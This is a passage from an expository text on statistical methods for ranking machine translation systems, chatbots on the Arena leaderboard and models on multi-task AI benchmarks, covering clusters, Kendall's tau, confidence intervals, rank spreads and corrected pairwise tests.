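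More clusters are an improvement only if they reflect differences in translation quality, because a measure with a consistent bias can also separate systems very reliably. Kocmi and colleagues found such a problem in the scores for English to Serbian, a language with two alphabets. The task asked for Cyrillic, and some segments in the Latin alphabet lost points for that reason alone, with scores ranging inconsistently from 10 to 90.

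A researcher with translation experience then rejudged nine entrants' translations of 40 of the documents. UvA-MT, which had written almost entirely in the Latin alphabet, did about as well as Claude 4, although it was four places lower in the official clusters. One person's judgment of 40 documents cannot overturn the official result, but it is a reason to doubt that all four boundaries reflect translation quality.

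The number of annotators also matters. One person judged all the English-to-Czech translations, and the result has eight clusters. The test allows for chance in the choice of segments, but not in the choice of annotator. If that annotator prefers a certain style, more segments will only make the preference look more significant.

In 2026 the contest collected 102,060 annotation items on 48 systems, according to *In the Blind* (2026), a paper on one of the entries. WMT (2026) had planned for people to judge every entry, using contrastive evaluation and dynamic sampling of what to judge. If the sampling gives some systems more judgments than others, the systems' scores will differ in precision, as those of P, Q, R and S do. The choice between the strict rule and the 2025 rule will then matter more.

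### Agreement between rankings

Researchers often want to know whether a cheaper or fairer evaluation would rank the systems the same way. They usually measure the agreement between two rankings with Kendall's tau. For rankings without ties, tau is the number of pairs of systems in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. It ranges from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones.

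If systems in the same cluster count as tied, a common version of tau is

τ = (C − D)/√(U₁ × U₂).

C is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and D is the number they put in opposite orders. U₁ and U₂ are the numbers of pairs not tied in the first and second rankings, respectively. A pair tied in only one ranking adds nothing to C or D but adds to U₁ or U₂, so it lowers the agreement.

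Zhang and Toral studied a flaw in the contests of 2016 to 2018. About half the text in each test set had originally been written in the target language and then translated into the source language. Such text was easier for systems to translate, perhaps because translations tend to be simpler than original writing. Zhang and Toral ranked the systems again on the other half alone and used tau to compare the result with the official ranking.

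The Chinese-to-English rankings show that clusters can move tau in either direction:

| | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | 16 | 14 |
| Pairs | 120 | 91 |
| Pairs that change order | 8 | 3 |
| Tau without ties | 0.867 | 0.934 |
| Clusters on the whole test set | 6 | 5 |
| Clusters on the original half | 4 | 3 |
| Tau with ties | 0.923 | 0.882 |

The figure 0.867 follows from the two rankings that Zhang and Toral print for 2017. Their table of coefficients has 0.633, which does not match those rankings. The other three coefficients match the printed rankings.

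In both years, every pair that changes order is tied in at least one of the two rankings, so no pair is in opposite orders once ties are counted. All the remaining disagreement comes from pairs tied in only one ranking. For 2018, C is 43, D is 0, U₁ is 54 and U₂ is 44, which gives 43/√(54 × 44) = 0.882. Eleven pairs are separate on the whole test set but tied on the original half, and one pair is tied on the whole test set but separate on the original half.

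Half a test set also yields fewer judgments, so fewer differences reach significance and clusters merge. Tau with ties therefore falls partly because the second evaluation is smaller, even if the original text has no effect on which systems are better. A fairer comparison would use a random half of the whole test set to measure how much agreement falls from losing data alone.

Zhang and Toral conclude that tau is higher with ties, and that systems that change rank tend to stay in their cluster. In their table, however, the mean tau is higher with ties in seven of the 17 translation directions and lower in nine. The incorrect value for 2017 makes agreement without ties look worse than it was, so correcting it would not strengthen their conclusion about tau.

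Treating clusters as ties still makes sense when the alternative is to count every swap between systems that no test can tell apart. Kim, Zouhar and colleagues (2026) give this reason in *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* for grouping systems with pairwise tests, as WMT does. They tested whether annotators who see a whole document reward consistency across its paragraphs. Ten professional translators scored English-to-Korean translations in their original form and in a mixed form, where each document combined segments from different systems.

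The scores did not reflect the inconsistency of the mixed documents, which averaged 86.93 against 86.11 for the originals, and the rankings of the systems were nearly identical. But people could notice it. Shown matched passages by Kim and colleagues and asked which one was the work of a single translator, people chose the original in 87.3 per cent of trials.

The aim here is to show that two rankings agree, and clusters alone would be a lenient test of that because larger clusters leave fewer pairs that could appear in opposite orders. Kim and colleagues also required the lower end of the confidence interval for tau, calculated on the average scores without clusters, to reach 0.667. For ten systems, a tau that high allows at most seven of the 45 pairs to change order.

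## The Arena chatbot leaderboard: ranks computed from confidence intervals

Arena is a website where people compare chatbots. A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer before learning the models' names. The site opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a project of the research organisation LMSYS, and later became a company, named first LMArena and then Arena. On 22 November 2026, its text leaderboard covered 427 models and 9.24 million votes (Arena, 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, 7 more than Gemini 4 Argon.

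Arena computes each model's rank directly from confidence intervals, and it has done so in two ways. It has never used clusters, which WMT publishes alongside its rank ranges.

### From votes to scores

Arena's scores come from a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each competitor has one score, and the chance that one beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. On Arena's scale, the probability that A beats B is

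1/(1 + 10^((score of B − score of A)/400)).

Two models with equal scores have even chances of winning a vote, and a 400-point lead gives a model odds of 10 to 1. A 7-point lead, like Gemini 4 Carbon's, gives it a 51 per cent chance.

Suppose A beats B in 60 of 100 votes, and B beats C in 60 of 100. Each result gives odds of 1.5 to 1, which corresponds to a gap of about 70 points. A is then about 141 points above C and should beat C with odds of 2.25 to 1, or 69 per cent of the time, even if nobody has compared the two. If people do compare them and A wins only 60 per cent of the votes, no three scores fit all the results exactly. Arena uses the scores that make the observed votes most probable.

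Like average ranks for classifiers, this procedure puts all the results on one scale, so three models in an evenly balanced cycle get the same score.

A single score also averages over everything that visitors ask. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) grouped the prompts by topic and had GPT-4 Turbo judge 30 answers per topic from GPT-4 and Llama-2-70b-chat. GPT-4 won 96.7 per cent of the comparisons on programming games in Python, but only 53.3 per cent on film recommendations. Two models with similar scores may therefore differ a lot on a particular kind of task.

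At first the site used the Elo system from chess, which adjusts both players' ratings after every game and so gives recent games more weight. In December 2023 it switched to fitting all the votes at once, ignoring their order. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) explains that the site could do this because it has the complete record of votes and because most language models, unlike chess players, stay the same after release. The new scores were very close to the old ones. The main gain was in the confidence intervals, which had been too wide.

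### Intervals for the scores

Resampling the votes many times, as WMT did with its judgments, can give a confidence interval for a score by showing how much the score varies. Chiang and colleagues preferred a formula called the sandwich estimator. The usual standard-error formula assumes that the Bradley–Terry probabilities are correct. The sandwich estimator instead measures how widely the votes scatter around those probabilities, so it remains valid in large samples even if the model is only roughly right.

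According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), Arena computed the public leaderboard's confidence intervals by resampling until July 2025, when it switched to a formula that gives nearly the same intervals with much less computation. In the same update, Arena began to give more weight to votes on pairs of models that are rarely compared. New models have far fewer votes than old ones, and the weights keep the most frequent pairings from dominating the scores. The weights also make the scores more variable, so Arena warned that the intervals would widen and more models would tie, although neither the models nor the votes had changed.

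### The 2024 rule

Chiang and colleagues define a model's rank as one plus the number of models whose intervals lie wholly above its own. In the running example, only A's interval lies wholly above another, C's. A and B therefore share first place and C ranks second, even though B and C are tied.

WMT found the best rank in its earlier ranges by the same kind of count, using significance tests instead of intervals. It also counted the systems that were significantly worse to find a worst rank, which Arena's 2024 rule did not report.

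A model always ranks ahead of any model whose interval lies wholly below its own. Among tied models, however, the ranks can contradict the scores. Here are three other models, the last with a much wider interval because it has few votes:

| Model | Score | Interval | Models wholly above | Rank under the 2024 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1500 | 1496 to 1504 | none | 1 |
| B | 1490 | 1486 to 1494 | A | 2 |
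| C | 1485 | 1465 to 1505 | none | 1 |

C shares first place with A, and B comes second despite having a higher score than C. C ranks above B because there are too few votes to show that A is better than C, not because there is evidence that C is better than B. In an interval order, a competitor with a wide interval rarely loses, which is also why the longest-chain method favoured erratic programs.

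The effect is extreme when models have very few votes. In the 21 December table of LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025), the ten highest-scoring models have between 139 and 1,111 votes each. The top model has a score of 1503, plus or minus 47 points. No model's confidence interval lies wholly above any of theirs, so the 2024 rule would have put all ten in first place. Arena's policy, set out in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), requires at least 1,000 votes before a model appears on the leaderboard. This limits the problem but does not remove it, because other models may have fifty times as many votes.

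### What the rule guarantees

If there is at least a 95 per cent chance that every model's interval contains its true score, the 2024 rule guarantees at least a 95 per cent chance that no model is ranked worse than its true rank.

If every interval contains its model's true score, any model whose interval lies wholly above C's has a higher true score than C. Every model counted as above C in the published ranking is therefore also above C in the true ranking, so C's published rank cannot be worse than its true rank.

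The guarantee covers only the error of ranking a model too low, so a rule that put every model in first place would satisfy it. Chiang and colleagues note that counting from the other end would give the opposite guarantee, that no model ranks higher than its true rank.

The guarantee also requires every interval to contain its model's true score at the same time, which is much less likely than any one interval doing so. With 427 separate 95 per cent intervals, about 21 would miss the true score on average. Even with 50 models, all the intervals would be correct only about 8 per cent of the time if their errors were independent. One incorrect interval can give several models the wrong rank.

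Chiang and colleagues therefore also computed wider intervals from a joint confidence region for all the scores. For 50 models, these intervals extend about 8.1 standard errors on either side of each score, compared with 1.96 when each interval is computed separately. The researchers published both sets and acknowledged that, strictly speaking, the ranking requires the wider set.

A simpler correction widens the intervals less. If each interval's chance of error is 5 per cent divided by the number of models, the chance that at least one interval is wrong is at most 5 per cent. Each interval must then extend 3.29 standard errors either side of the estimate for 50 models, and 3.85 for 427, so intervals about twice the usual width would be enough for the whole leaderboard.

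The published intervals do not include this correction. In the sample table that comes with *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's code for computing the leaderboard, Gemini 2.5 Pro has a score of 1124.07 and a standard error of 3.29. Its interval runs from 1117.61 to 1130.53, which is 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. The formal guarantee therefore does not apply to the published ranks.

For a single pair, though, even these intervals rarely show a false difference. If two models are equal and their scores are independent and equally precise, their intervals will fail to overlap only about 0.6 per cent of the time. False differences become more likely when each model is compared with hundreds of others.

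### Raw ranks and rank spreads

The site announced a new system on 14 November 2025, the date that LMArena (2026) gives for the post. In that announcement, Arena says that the change makes the rankings easier to interpret and more accurate about uncertainty, and thanks users for their suggestions. Each model now has two entries:

- The raw rank is its position by score. Every model has its own, so there are no shared places.
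- The rank spread runs from the best rank the model could have to the worst.

A model's best rank is its old rank, which is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. Its worst rank is one plus the number of other models whose intervals extend above the bottom of its own. The announcement omits the word "other", and a literal count would include the model itself and make every worst rank one place too low. The ranks on the site match the count that excludes the model itself.

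The best rank in a model's spread is the rank it would have if its true score were at the top of its interval and every other model's were at the bottom. The worst is the rank it would have in the reverse case. If every model's interval contained its true score, each true rank would lie between that model's best and worst ranks.

In the example with the wide interval, the raw ranks are 1 for A, 2 for B and 3 for C, in line with the scores. The spreads are:

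- A: 1–2, because only C's interval reaches above 1496.
- B: 2–3, because A is wholly above it and C might be.
- C: 1–3, because its interval overlaps both of the others.

This is a clear improvement for B and C. The 2024 rule presented C's best possible rank as though it were an estimate, while the new system gives the estimate and the uncertainty separately. However, the raw ranks place even statistically tied models in order, so anyone who quotes them without the spreads will make the leaderboard look more certain than it is.

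Arena's announcement adds that two models are tied if their spreads overlap. By this definition A and B are tied, since both spreads include rank 2, yet A's interval lies wholly above B's. From best to worst, the possible orders are CAB, ACB and ABC. A is above B in all three, and they are never second in the same order. The spreads list each model's possible ranks separately, so they don't show which combinations are possible.

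Suppose one model's confidence interval lies wholly above another's, with a gap between them. A third interval that spans the gap makes the two models' rank spreads more likely to overlap, because it adds a place to the better model's worst rank but not to the other model's best rank. An interval that lies entirely inside the gap has the opposite effect. The spreads overlap if more intervals span the gap than lie inside it. Adding one poorly measured model to the leaderboard can therefore turn a clear difference between two others into a tie.

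Models with overlapping intervals always have overlapping spreads, so the new definition keeps all the old ties and adds more. Comparing two models' intervals is a better way to tell whether they differ than comparing their spreads, and testing the difference between their scores is better still. Some other benchmarks build rank intervals from corrected pairwise tests, which avoids the extra conservatism of comparing separate intervals.

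### The top of the table

The following rows come from a recent version of the leaderboard for text on the website of Arena, which lists each model's maker:

| Raw rank | Maker | Score | Votes | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Google | 1526 ± 10 | 4,273 | 1–3 |
| 2 | Google | 1522 ± 5 | 20,779 | 1–3 |
| 3 | Meta | 1511 ± 6 | 12,696 | 1–8 |
| 4 | Anthropic | 1507 ± 6 | 15,793 | 3–10 |
| 14 | Meta | 1491 ± 4 | 45,519 | 9–28 |
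| 15 | Google | 1490 ± 9 | 4,741 | 7–33 |
| 21 | Google | 1487 ± 3 | 132,181 | 13–31 |
| 24 | Moonshot | 1485 ± 10 | 3,995 | 9–50 |

The first- and fourth-place models follow the same pattern as A and B in the example. Their intervals, 1516 to 1536 and 1501 to 1513, do not overlap, but both models' rank spreads include rank 3. This happens because the third-place model's interval, 1505 to 1517, overlaps both of theirs.

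The lower end of each spread is the rank that the 2024 rule would have given. Under that rule, the top three models would have shared first place, which describes them fairly, but the model in 15th place would have ranked ahead of the one in 14th. Moonshot's model would also have ranked ninth and the Google model with 132,181 votes thirteenth, although the Google model has the higher score.

Ties defined by overlapping spreads do not chain either. The fourth-place model's spread overlaps those of the first and the fourteenth, but the spreads of the first and the fourteenth do not overlap each other.

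### Tied votes

Visitors who cannot choose between two answers may vote for a tie or mark both as bad. Such a vote is one person's opinion of two answers to one prompt, while a tie on the leaderboard compares two models using all the votes. The two kinds of tie are largely unrelated. For example, if 1,000 people compare two models and each model wins 500 votes, the models are tied even though nobody voted for a tie.

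A model can also have a statistically significant lead over another when most of the votes between them are ties. Suppose it has 220 wins, 600 tied votes and 180 losses. Arena counts a tied vote as half a win and half a loss, so the model has 520 wins out of 1,000, or 52 per cent. The sandwich estimator gives this share a standard error of 1.0 percentage point, which is smaller than it would be without ties because a half-win is closer to the average than a win or a loss. The share is therefore 2.0 standard errors above 50 per cent, which is just significant.

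Treating the 1,000 votes as coin tosses would give a standard error of 1.58 points and leave the two models statistically tied. Discarding the tied votes gives 220 wins out of 400, or 55 per cent, with a standard error of 2.5 points. The lead over 50 per cent is again 2.0 standard errors, so tied votes add almost nothing to the evidence about which model is better.

Tied votes do affect the size of the gap, which in this example is 14 points if they count as half and 35 points if they are left out. In Arena's own figures, leaving out tied votes increases the first-place model's lead over a Meta model in 310th place from 249 to 356 points. The intervals also widen, and the top two models keep their spreads of 1–3. Tied votes make up 23 per cent of the first-place model's votes and 34 per cent of the Meta model's.

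Such percentages also depend on how the site collects votes. Since May 2026, Arena has included votes from ordinary chats, which it turns into comparisons between two models. It uses only comparisons in which the visitor picks a winner, so this source contains no tied votes.

### A threshold for each vote

In 1967, the statisticians P. V. Rao and L. L. Kupper proposed a model that explains why people vote for a tie. Counting a tie as half a win is convenient but doesn't explain this. In their model, each voter perceives the difference between the two competitors with some random error. If the perceived difference exceeds a threshold, η, the voter picks the one that seems better, and otherwise calls it a tie. The threshold is the just noticeable difference from the coffee example, but the model adds random error to what the voter perceives.

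If x is the true difference between i and j in the natural units of the Bradley–Terry model, in which a difference of 1 multiplies the odds by e, the probabilities are

- i wins: 1/(1 + e^(η − x));
- j wins: 1/(1 + e^(η + x));
- tie: (e^(2η) − 1) × (probability that i wins) × (probability that j wins).

With a threshold of zero, ties disappear and the Bradley–Terry model remains. Suppose the threshold is 0.69, which is 120 points on Arena's scale. The model then predicts these results:

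| Gap in points | Stronger model wins | Tied vote | Weaker model wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 120 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 241 | 67% | 22% | 11% |

Tied votes are most common between models of equal ability and become rarer as the gap in ability grows. With a single threshold, how often two models tie depends only on this gap. In practice, it must also depend on the prompt. Two models of very different ability may both answer an easy question correctly or both fail a very hard one, while voters may still prefer one of two equally good poems because their tastes differ.

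A more flexible version gives each pair of models its own threshold. Two versions of the same model can then tie often because their answers are nearly identical, while two unrelated models with equally close scores tie less often. Estimating every threshold separately is impractical because 427 models form 90,951 pairs, and the models in many of those pairs are rarely compared. The thresholds can instead be calculated from a few numbers for each model. In the simplest case, each model has one number, and a pair's threshold is the sum of its two models' numbers. Additional numbers allow particular pairs to depart from this pattern.

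A visitor could vote answers A and B a tie, and B and C a tie, yet still prefer A to C. The site never records such a case because each visitor sees only two answers to a prompt.

Ties on the leaderboard come from a shortage of votes, not from these thresholds. However large the threshold for a single vote, a small difference between two models still changes some votes, and enough votes will make that difference statistically significant and break the tie.

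### How few votes can change the leader

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the leader. Because trying every combination would take far too long, they estimated how much each vote affects the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and recalculated all the scores. Any change they report is therefore real, although a smaller set of votes might sometimes have been enough.

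Removing two votes from a set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes was enough to swap the top two models, both versions of GPT-4. In each of those two votes, one of these versions had lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd in one case and 45th in the other. Surprising results like these have the most influence in a Bradley–Terry model. If a model has a 90 per cent chance of winning, a loss lowers its score nine times as much as a win raises it.

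Huang and colleagues also tested the 2024 rule by looking for votes whose removal would change the group of models in first place. The table shows how many votes it was enough to remove from each leaderboard. The first four leaderboards use votes from the public, while MT-bench uses expert judgments on 80 carefully designed questions.

| Leaderboard | Total votes | Removed to change the highest-scoring model | Removed to change the first-place group |
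|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 29 |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 125 |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 25 |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 160 |
| MT-bench | 3,355 | 92 | 92 |

Ranking by intervals usually makes first place more stable, because two models that share it can swap scores without changing rank. On Search Arena, however, changing the first-place group took fewer votes than changing the leader, because a model joins the group as soon as its interval touches the leader's.

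These are worst cases. When Huang and colleagues removed 1 per cent of the Chatbot Arena votes at random, about 575 each time, the same model stayed on top in 77 of 100 trials. On all the other leaderboards they tested, it stayed on top every time. The result for two votes means that a few careless or malicious votes could decide which of two nearly equal models comes first, even though small accidents of sampling usually leave the top model in place.

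The problem also affects sports rankings. The same method, applied to a Bradley–Terry ranking of NBA teams, changed the top team by removing only 17 of 109,892 games. When the top two are nearly level, very few results separate them, but a ranking without shared places must still put one of them first.

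## AI benchmarks with many tasks: intervals for ranks and sets of possible winners

A leaderboard that gives each model a range of ranks does not have to decide which models share a place. WMT and Arena publish such ranges but do not guarantee that the ranges contain the true ranks. Statisticians have worked out ranges with that guarantee, first for league tables of schools, hospitals and countries, and more recently for AI benchmarks with many tasks.

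### League tables of schools and countries

In *League Tables and Their Limitations*, Goldstein and Spiegelhalter (1996) warned that uncertainty limits how precisely schools and hospitals can be compared. Adjusting schools' exam results for pupils' attainment at entry makes a league table fairer but does not remove the uncertainty. They also described two hypothetical schools, one better with pupils who start with low scores and the other better with pupils who start with high scores. Which school ranks higher depends on the pupils, just as the ranking of AI models can depend on the task.

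The international PISA study tests 15-year-olds and ranks countries by their average scores. *csranks* (Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024) describes software that calculates a range for each country's rank. In mathematics in 2018, the United Kingdom came 13th of 37 countries, with a 95 per cent range from 7th to 23rd. The ranges are much narrower at the bottom of the table, where Colombia's contains only 37th place and Mexico's and Chile's contain two places each.

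Ranges widen as lists grow longer and scores become noisier. BFI's *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility Across Neighborhoods and Academic Achievement* (2022), a University of Chicago brief on work by Magne Mogstad and colleagues, gives an extreme case. A housing programme in Seattle and the surrounding county helped low-income families move to neighbourhoods in the top third for upward mobility, the chance of rising to a higher income level. Mogstad and colleagues found that all but two of the 397 neighbourhoods could plausibly be in the top third.

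The brief's conclusion that such policies are "often simply moving people around to little or no effect" does not follow. The data do not show that the chosen neighbourhoods are better than the others, or that they are equal. For a family that has to choose, the neighbourhood with the higher estimate is still the better guess.

### Counting significant differences

These ranges come from counting the competitors that are significantly better and significantly worse, as WMT did before 2025. A tie can only widen the range, so the range can miss the true rank only if at least one significant difference is a false alarm. To guarantee the range, an analyst therefore has to limit the chance of any false alarm among the tests used to compute it.

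Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, do this with a correction that the statistician Sture Holm published in 1979. On each task, they run a paired test for every two models. To find the best rank of one model among five, they take the four p-values for whether each rival is better and arrange them from smallest to largest. They compare the smallest with the error level divided by four, the next with the level divided by three, and so on, and stop at the first p-value that exceeds its limit. With an error level of 0.025, the results might be:

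| Rival | p-value | Holm's limit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.004 | 0.025/4 = 0.0063 | significantly better |
| Q | 0.008 | 0.025/3 = 0.0083 | significantly better |
| R | 0.012 | 0.025/2 = 0.0125 | significantly better |
| S | 0.030 | 0.025/1 = 0.0250 | tie |

Three rivals are significantly better, so the model's best rank is 4. The simpler Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by four for every test, and with it only P would be significantly better.

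Holm's limits rise, but they still keep the chance of any false alarm to at most 0.025. Suppose two of the four rivals are not truly better. Both stay on the list until the first false alarm, so until then the limit is at most 0.025/2. The chance that either of their p-values falls below 0.025/2 is at most 2 × 0.025/2, or 0.025. The same argument works for any number of such rivals, whether or not the models' scores are correlated.

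Neuhof and Benjamini repeat the procedure for the models that might be worse, again with an error level of 0.025. The two levels add up to a 5 per cent chance that the range misses the true rank.

### Why resampling fails when models are equal

WMT formerly computed its rank ranges by resampling the data and recording how much the ranks changed. Neuhof and Benjamini compared this approach with their own in simulations, where the true ranks are known. If several models are equal, the true rank of each is the full range of places they occupy together. For example, three equal models at the top all have the true rank 1–3, and a computed range is correct only if it contains all three places.

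| Method | Correct ranges when some models are equal | Correct ranges when no models are equal |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling | 66.1% | 98.4% |
| Pairwise tests with Holm's correction | 98.4% | 99.9% |

Resampling fails because it treats the observed order as the truth and adds noise to it. If ten models are equal, one of them will still come first in the data. That model will almost never come last when the analyst resamples, so its range leaves out tenth place, even though it is no better than the others. Pairwise tests avoid this mistake because equal models usually tie, and a tie does not narrow the range.

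More data hardly improves the reliability of resampling. In a simulation with 30 models and a target of 95 per cent, resampling gave correct ranges 57 or 58 per cent of the time, whether there were 10 or 200 measurements per model. Its ranges were narrower than those from pairwise tests, so they look more informative than they are.

Exactly equal models are probably rare, but nearly equal models behave almost like them unless the sample is enormous. The simulations therefore matter most for crowded leaderboards.

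### Predicting the rank on a new task

A model has a separate range of ranks for each task in a benchmark. Neuhof and Benjamini summarise these ranges by predicting where the model would rank on a new task of the same kind. If its ranges on seven tasks are 1–3, 2–4, 2–5, 3–5, 3–6, 4–8 and 6–9, their method could predict a range of 2–8, using the second-lowest start and the second-highest end.

If the new task comes from the same source as the other seven, the lower end of its range is equally likely to take any of the eight places when all eight lower ends are sorted. The chance that it falls below the second-lowest of the original seven is at most 2/8, or 25 per cent. The chance that its upper end falls above the second-highest is also at most 25 per cent, so the new task's range lies within 2–8 at least half the time. That range may miss the true rank 5 per cent of the time, so the true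 rank lies within 2–8 at least 45 per cent of the time.

The published plots for both benchmarks use this guarantee, which is much weaker than the usual 95 per cent. In the simulations, these predictions contained the true rank between 69 and 99 per cent of the time, depending on the setting. With 51 tasks, a 95 per cent guarantee is possible only if the prediction runs from the best rank on any task to the worst, which may cover most of the leaderboard.

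TabArena compares programs that make predictions from tables of data. It ranks models by Elo score and gives confidence intervals only for the scores. Neuhof and Benjamini used its results for 44 models on 51 datasets. One version of k-nearest neighbours, a simple method that copies the outcomes of the most similar past cases, has a higher Elo score than five other models, but Neuhof and Benjamini's predictions put all versions of the method at the bottom. One possible reason is that a few unusually good results can raise an Elo score, while the prediction ignores roughly the most extreme quarter of the datasets at each end.

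Two of the best models, CatBoost and RealMLP, have identical predictions for different reasons. CatBoost has wide ranges on most datasets, so its rank is uncertain even on tasks it has already done. RealMLP has narrow ranges on some datasets and wide ones on others. On regression tasks, where the model predicts a number, RealMLP's ranges are narrower than CatBoost's, and Neuhof and Benjamini infer that RealMLP would probably do better on a new regression task. Narrow ranges alone cannot support this inference, because a model's rank can be known precisely and still be poor.

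The ranges on individual datasets may also be too narrow. Each model has 9 or 30 scores per dataset, which come from repeatedly splitting the same data into training and test sets. The paired t-test treats these scores as independent, even though they are computed from overlapping data.

MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. When 15 language models were compared, their rank ranges formed several distinct groups in high school macroeconomics but overlapped almost completely in abstract algebra. Neuhof and Benjamini set aside ten subjects and used the other 47 to predict each model's ranks on those ten. For every model, the predictions contained the rank ranges for the ten subjects at least 45 per cent of the time, as the theory requires.

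### New questions or new subjects

A model's range also depends on what the analyst treats as a random sample. In a second paper, *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) analysed the same MMLU results in several ways. They used 100 questions from each of the 57 subjects and 100 wordings of the prompt, giving 570,000 answers per model.

If every answer counts as a separate observation, each of the 15 models gets a single rank, with no ties. When each subject's average counts as one observation instead, the models' ranges of possible ranks overlap, and three models could be fourth. The average gap between any two models is the same in both analyses, but the standard error of that gap differs.

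For example, suppose two models differ on 36 per cent of the answers, and the gap between them has a standard deviation of 5 points across subjects. The standard error is about 0.08 points if the 570,000 answers are treated as the observations, and 0.66 points if the 57 subjects are. A 1-point gap is highly significant in the first analysis and a tie in the second.

The analysis by subject is the right one for predicting how models will do on new subjects. Treating all 570,000 answers as independent is hard to defend even for new questions on the same subjects, because each question appears 100 times. The wording of the prompt mattered much less. When Neuhof and Benjamini treated each wording as one observation, the ranks were about as clear as with all the answers, even with only 57 wordings.

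Very precise ranks can also separate models whose differences are too small to matter. To avoid this, Neuhof and Benjamini suggest calling one model better only if the data show that it leads by more than a chosen margin, such as 2 points. This creates more ties, which do not necessarily chain.

### A guarantee for one model or for all

When each model's range of ranks has a separate 95 per cent guarantee, the chance that every range in the table is correct can be lower than 95 per cent. The same is true of Arena's separate confidence intervals for scores. A separate guarantee is enough for someone who chose a model before seeing the results, but not for a reader who scans the table and picks out the most striking range, because a striking range is more likely than others to be wrong.

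Chetverikov and colleagues calculated the United Kingdom's range of 7th to 23rd using only its comparisons with the other 36 countries. Another version of their method guarantees all 37 ranges at once and gives Germany a range of 7th to 24th. Both versions repeatedly simulate the errors in the scores and record the largest error in any relevant difference, measured in standard errors. They use the 95th percentile of these largest errors as the threshold. Tukey's test for crop trials uses the same idea.

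A guarantee that covers the rank ranges of all models at once requires applying Holm's correction to a single list of tests, with every pair tested in both directions. For 15 models, that list has 210 tests, compared with 28 for one model's range (14 for each end). The largest gap must then exceed about 3.49 standard errors to be significant, instead of 2.91.

Arena's rank spreads use no such correction, but most of them are close to corrected ranges. Neuhof and Benjamini used Arena's votes on 45 models to calculate ranges with the separate guarantee. Of these ranges, 23 were identical to Arena's, 21 were wider and one was narrower, and most of the differences were only a place or two. Arena's overlap rule happens to be strict enough to make up for most of the missing correction. For equally precise, independent scores, it requires a gap of 2.77 standard errors of the difference, while Holm's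 correction for 45 models starts at 3.25 and falls to 1.96 for the last test.

### Combining human and AI judgments

An earlier method gives a guarantee for all models at once when most of the judgments come from an AI system. *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Straitouri and colleagues, 2024) ranks chatbots by how often people would prefer their answers to those of another chatbot chosen at random. Human judgments are expensive, and AI judgments are cheap but may be biased, so the method uses a small number of human judgments to correct a large number of AI ones.

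Suppose an AI judge prefers a chatbot in 60 per cent of a large set of comparisons. On a smaller set that people have also judged, the AI judge prefers it in 62 per cent and people in 55 per cent. The AI judge seems to overrate the chatbot by 7 points, so the corrected estimate is 53 per cent. In practice, the method also adjusts how much weight the AI judgments get.

The method then finds a region that contains all the true win rates with 95 per cent probability, provided there are enough human judgments. It counts two chatbots as different if one has the higher win rate everywhere in the region. Counting these differences gives each chatbot a range of possible ranks. The region replaces a correction such as Holm's, but it is stricter. For 12 chatbots, a gap must exceed 4.59 standard errors, whereas Tukey's test would require 3.27 for equally precise, independent scores.

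Chatzi and colleagues tested the method on 12 chatbots with votes from Chatbot Arena. They repeatedly drew 6,336 comparisons and used the rank ranges from all the human votes on them as the standard. The ranges based only on GPT-4's judgments of these comparisons were narrow but often wrong. The most likely rank differed from the standard for seven of the 12 chatbots, including the top two. Adding human votes on 990 of the comparisons reduced that number to three.

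An AI judge can therefore produce narrow ranges around the wrong ranks, and more of its judgments would narrow the ranges without correcting them. Still, combining GPT-4's judgments with the 990 human votes gave a better balance between narrow ranges and agreement with the standard than using the human votes alone.

### Comparing two models' ranges

These ranges are intervals, so ties defined by overlap do not chain, just as with Arena's rank spreads. Two models whose ranges overlap may still differ significantly. If X's worst rank is better than Y's best rank, the tests support ranking X above Y. In that case, the number of models significantly worse than X plus the number significantly better than Y is at least the total number of models. So either X and Y differ significantly, or some third model is in both counts, which makes it significantly worse than X and significantly better than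 Y.

### Checking the results more than once

Holm's correction assumes that the analyst looks at the results once, after a number of questions fixed in advance. But many evaluators watch the scores arrive and stop when the ranking seems clear. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated six equal models that answered 2,000 questions. With one planned look, ranges based on Holm's correction contained an error in 3 to 4 per cent of runs. With 200 looks, the ranges contained an error at some point in 30 per cent of runs using one statistical test and 51 per cent using another. Khosravi and Huo's own method made an error in 1.6 per cent of runs.

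The method uses an imaginary gambler for each ordered pair of models, A and B. The gambler starts with one dollar and bets on each question that A will score higher than B. If A is not truly better, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the chance that the gambler ever reaches 20 dollars is at most 5 per cent, however often anyone checks the total.

The method then considers every possible ordering of the models, including those where some are equal. For each ordering, it averages the money of all the gamblers whose bets would be fair or unfavourable if that ordering were true. It discards the ordering once the average reaches 20 dollars, and publishes only what is true in all the remaining orderings.

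Three models have 13 possible orderings. If the data rule out every ordering that does not put A above C, five remain:

- A, then B, then C
- B, then A, then C
- A, then C, then B
- A and B equal, then C
- A, then B and C equal

All five remaining orderings put A above C, but they agree on nothing else. The method therefore reports one significant difference, between A and C, and gives the possible ranks as 1–2 for A, 1–3 for B and 2–3 for C. A tie means only that the remaining orderings disagree about a pair, so B can tie with both A and C even though A ranks above C. The reported differences form a partial order as long as the true ordering has not been discarded by mistake.

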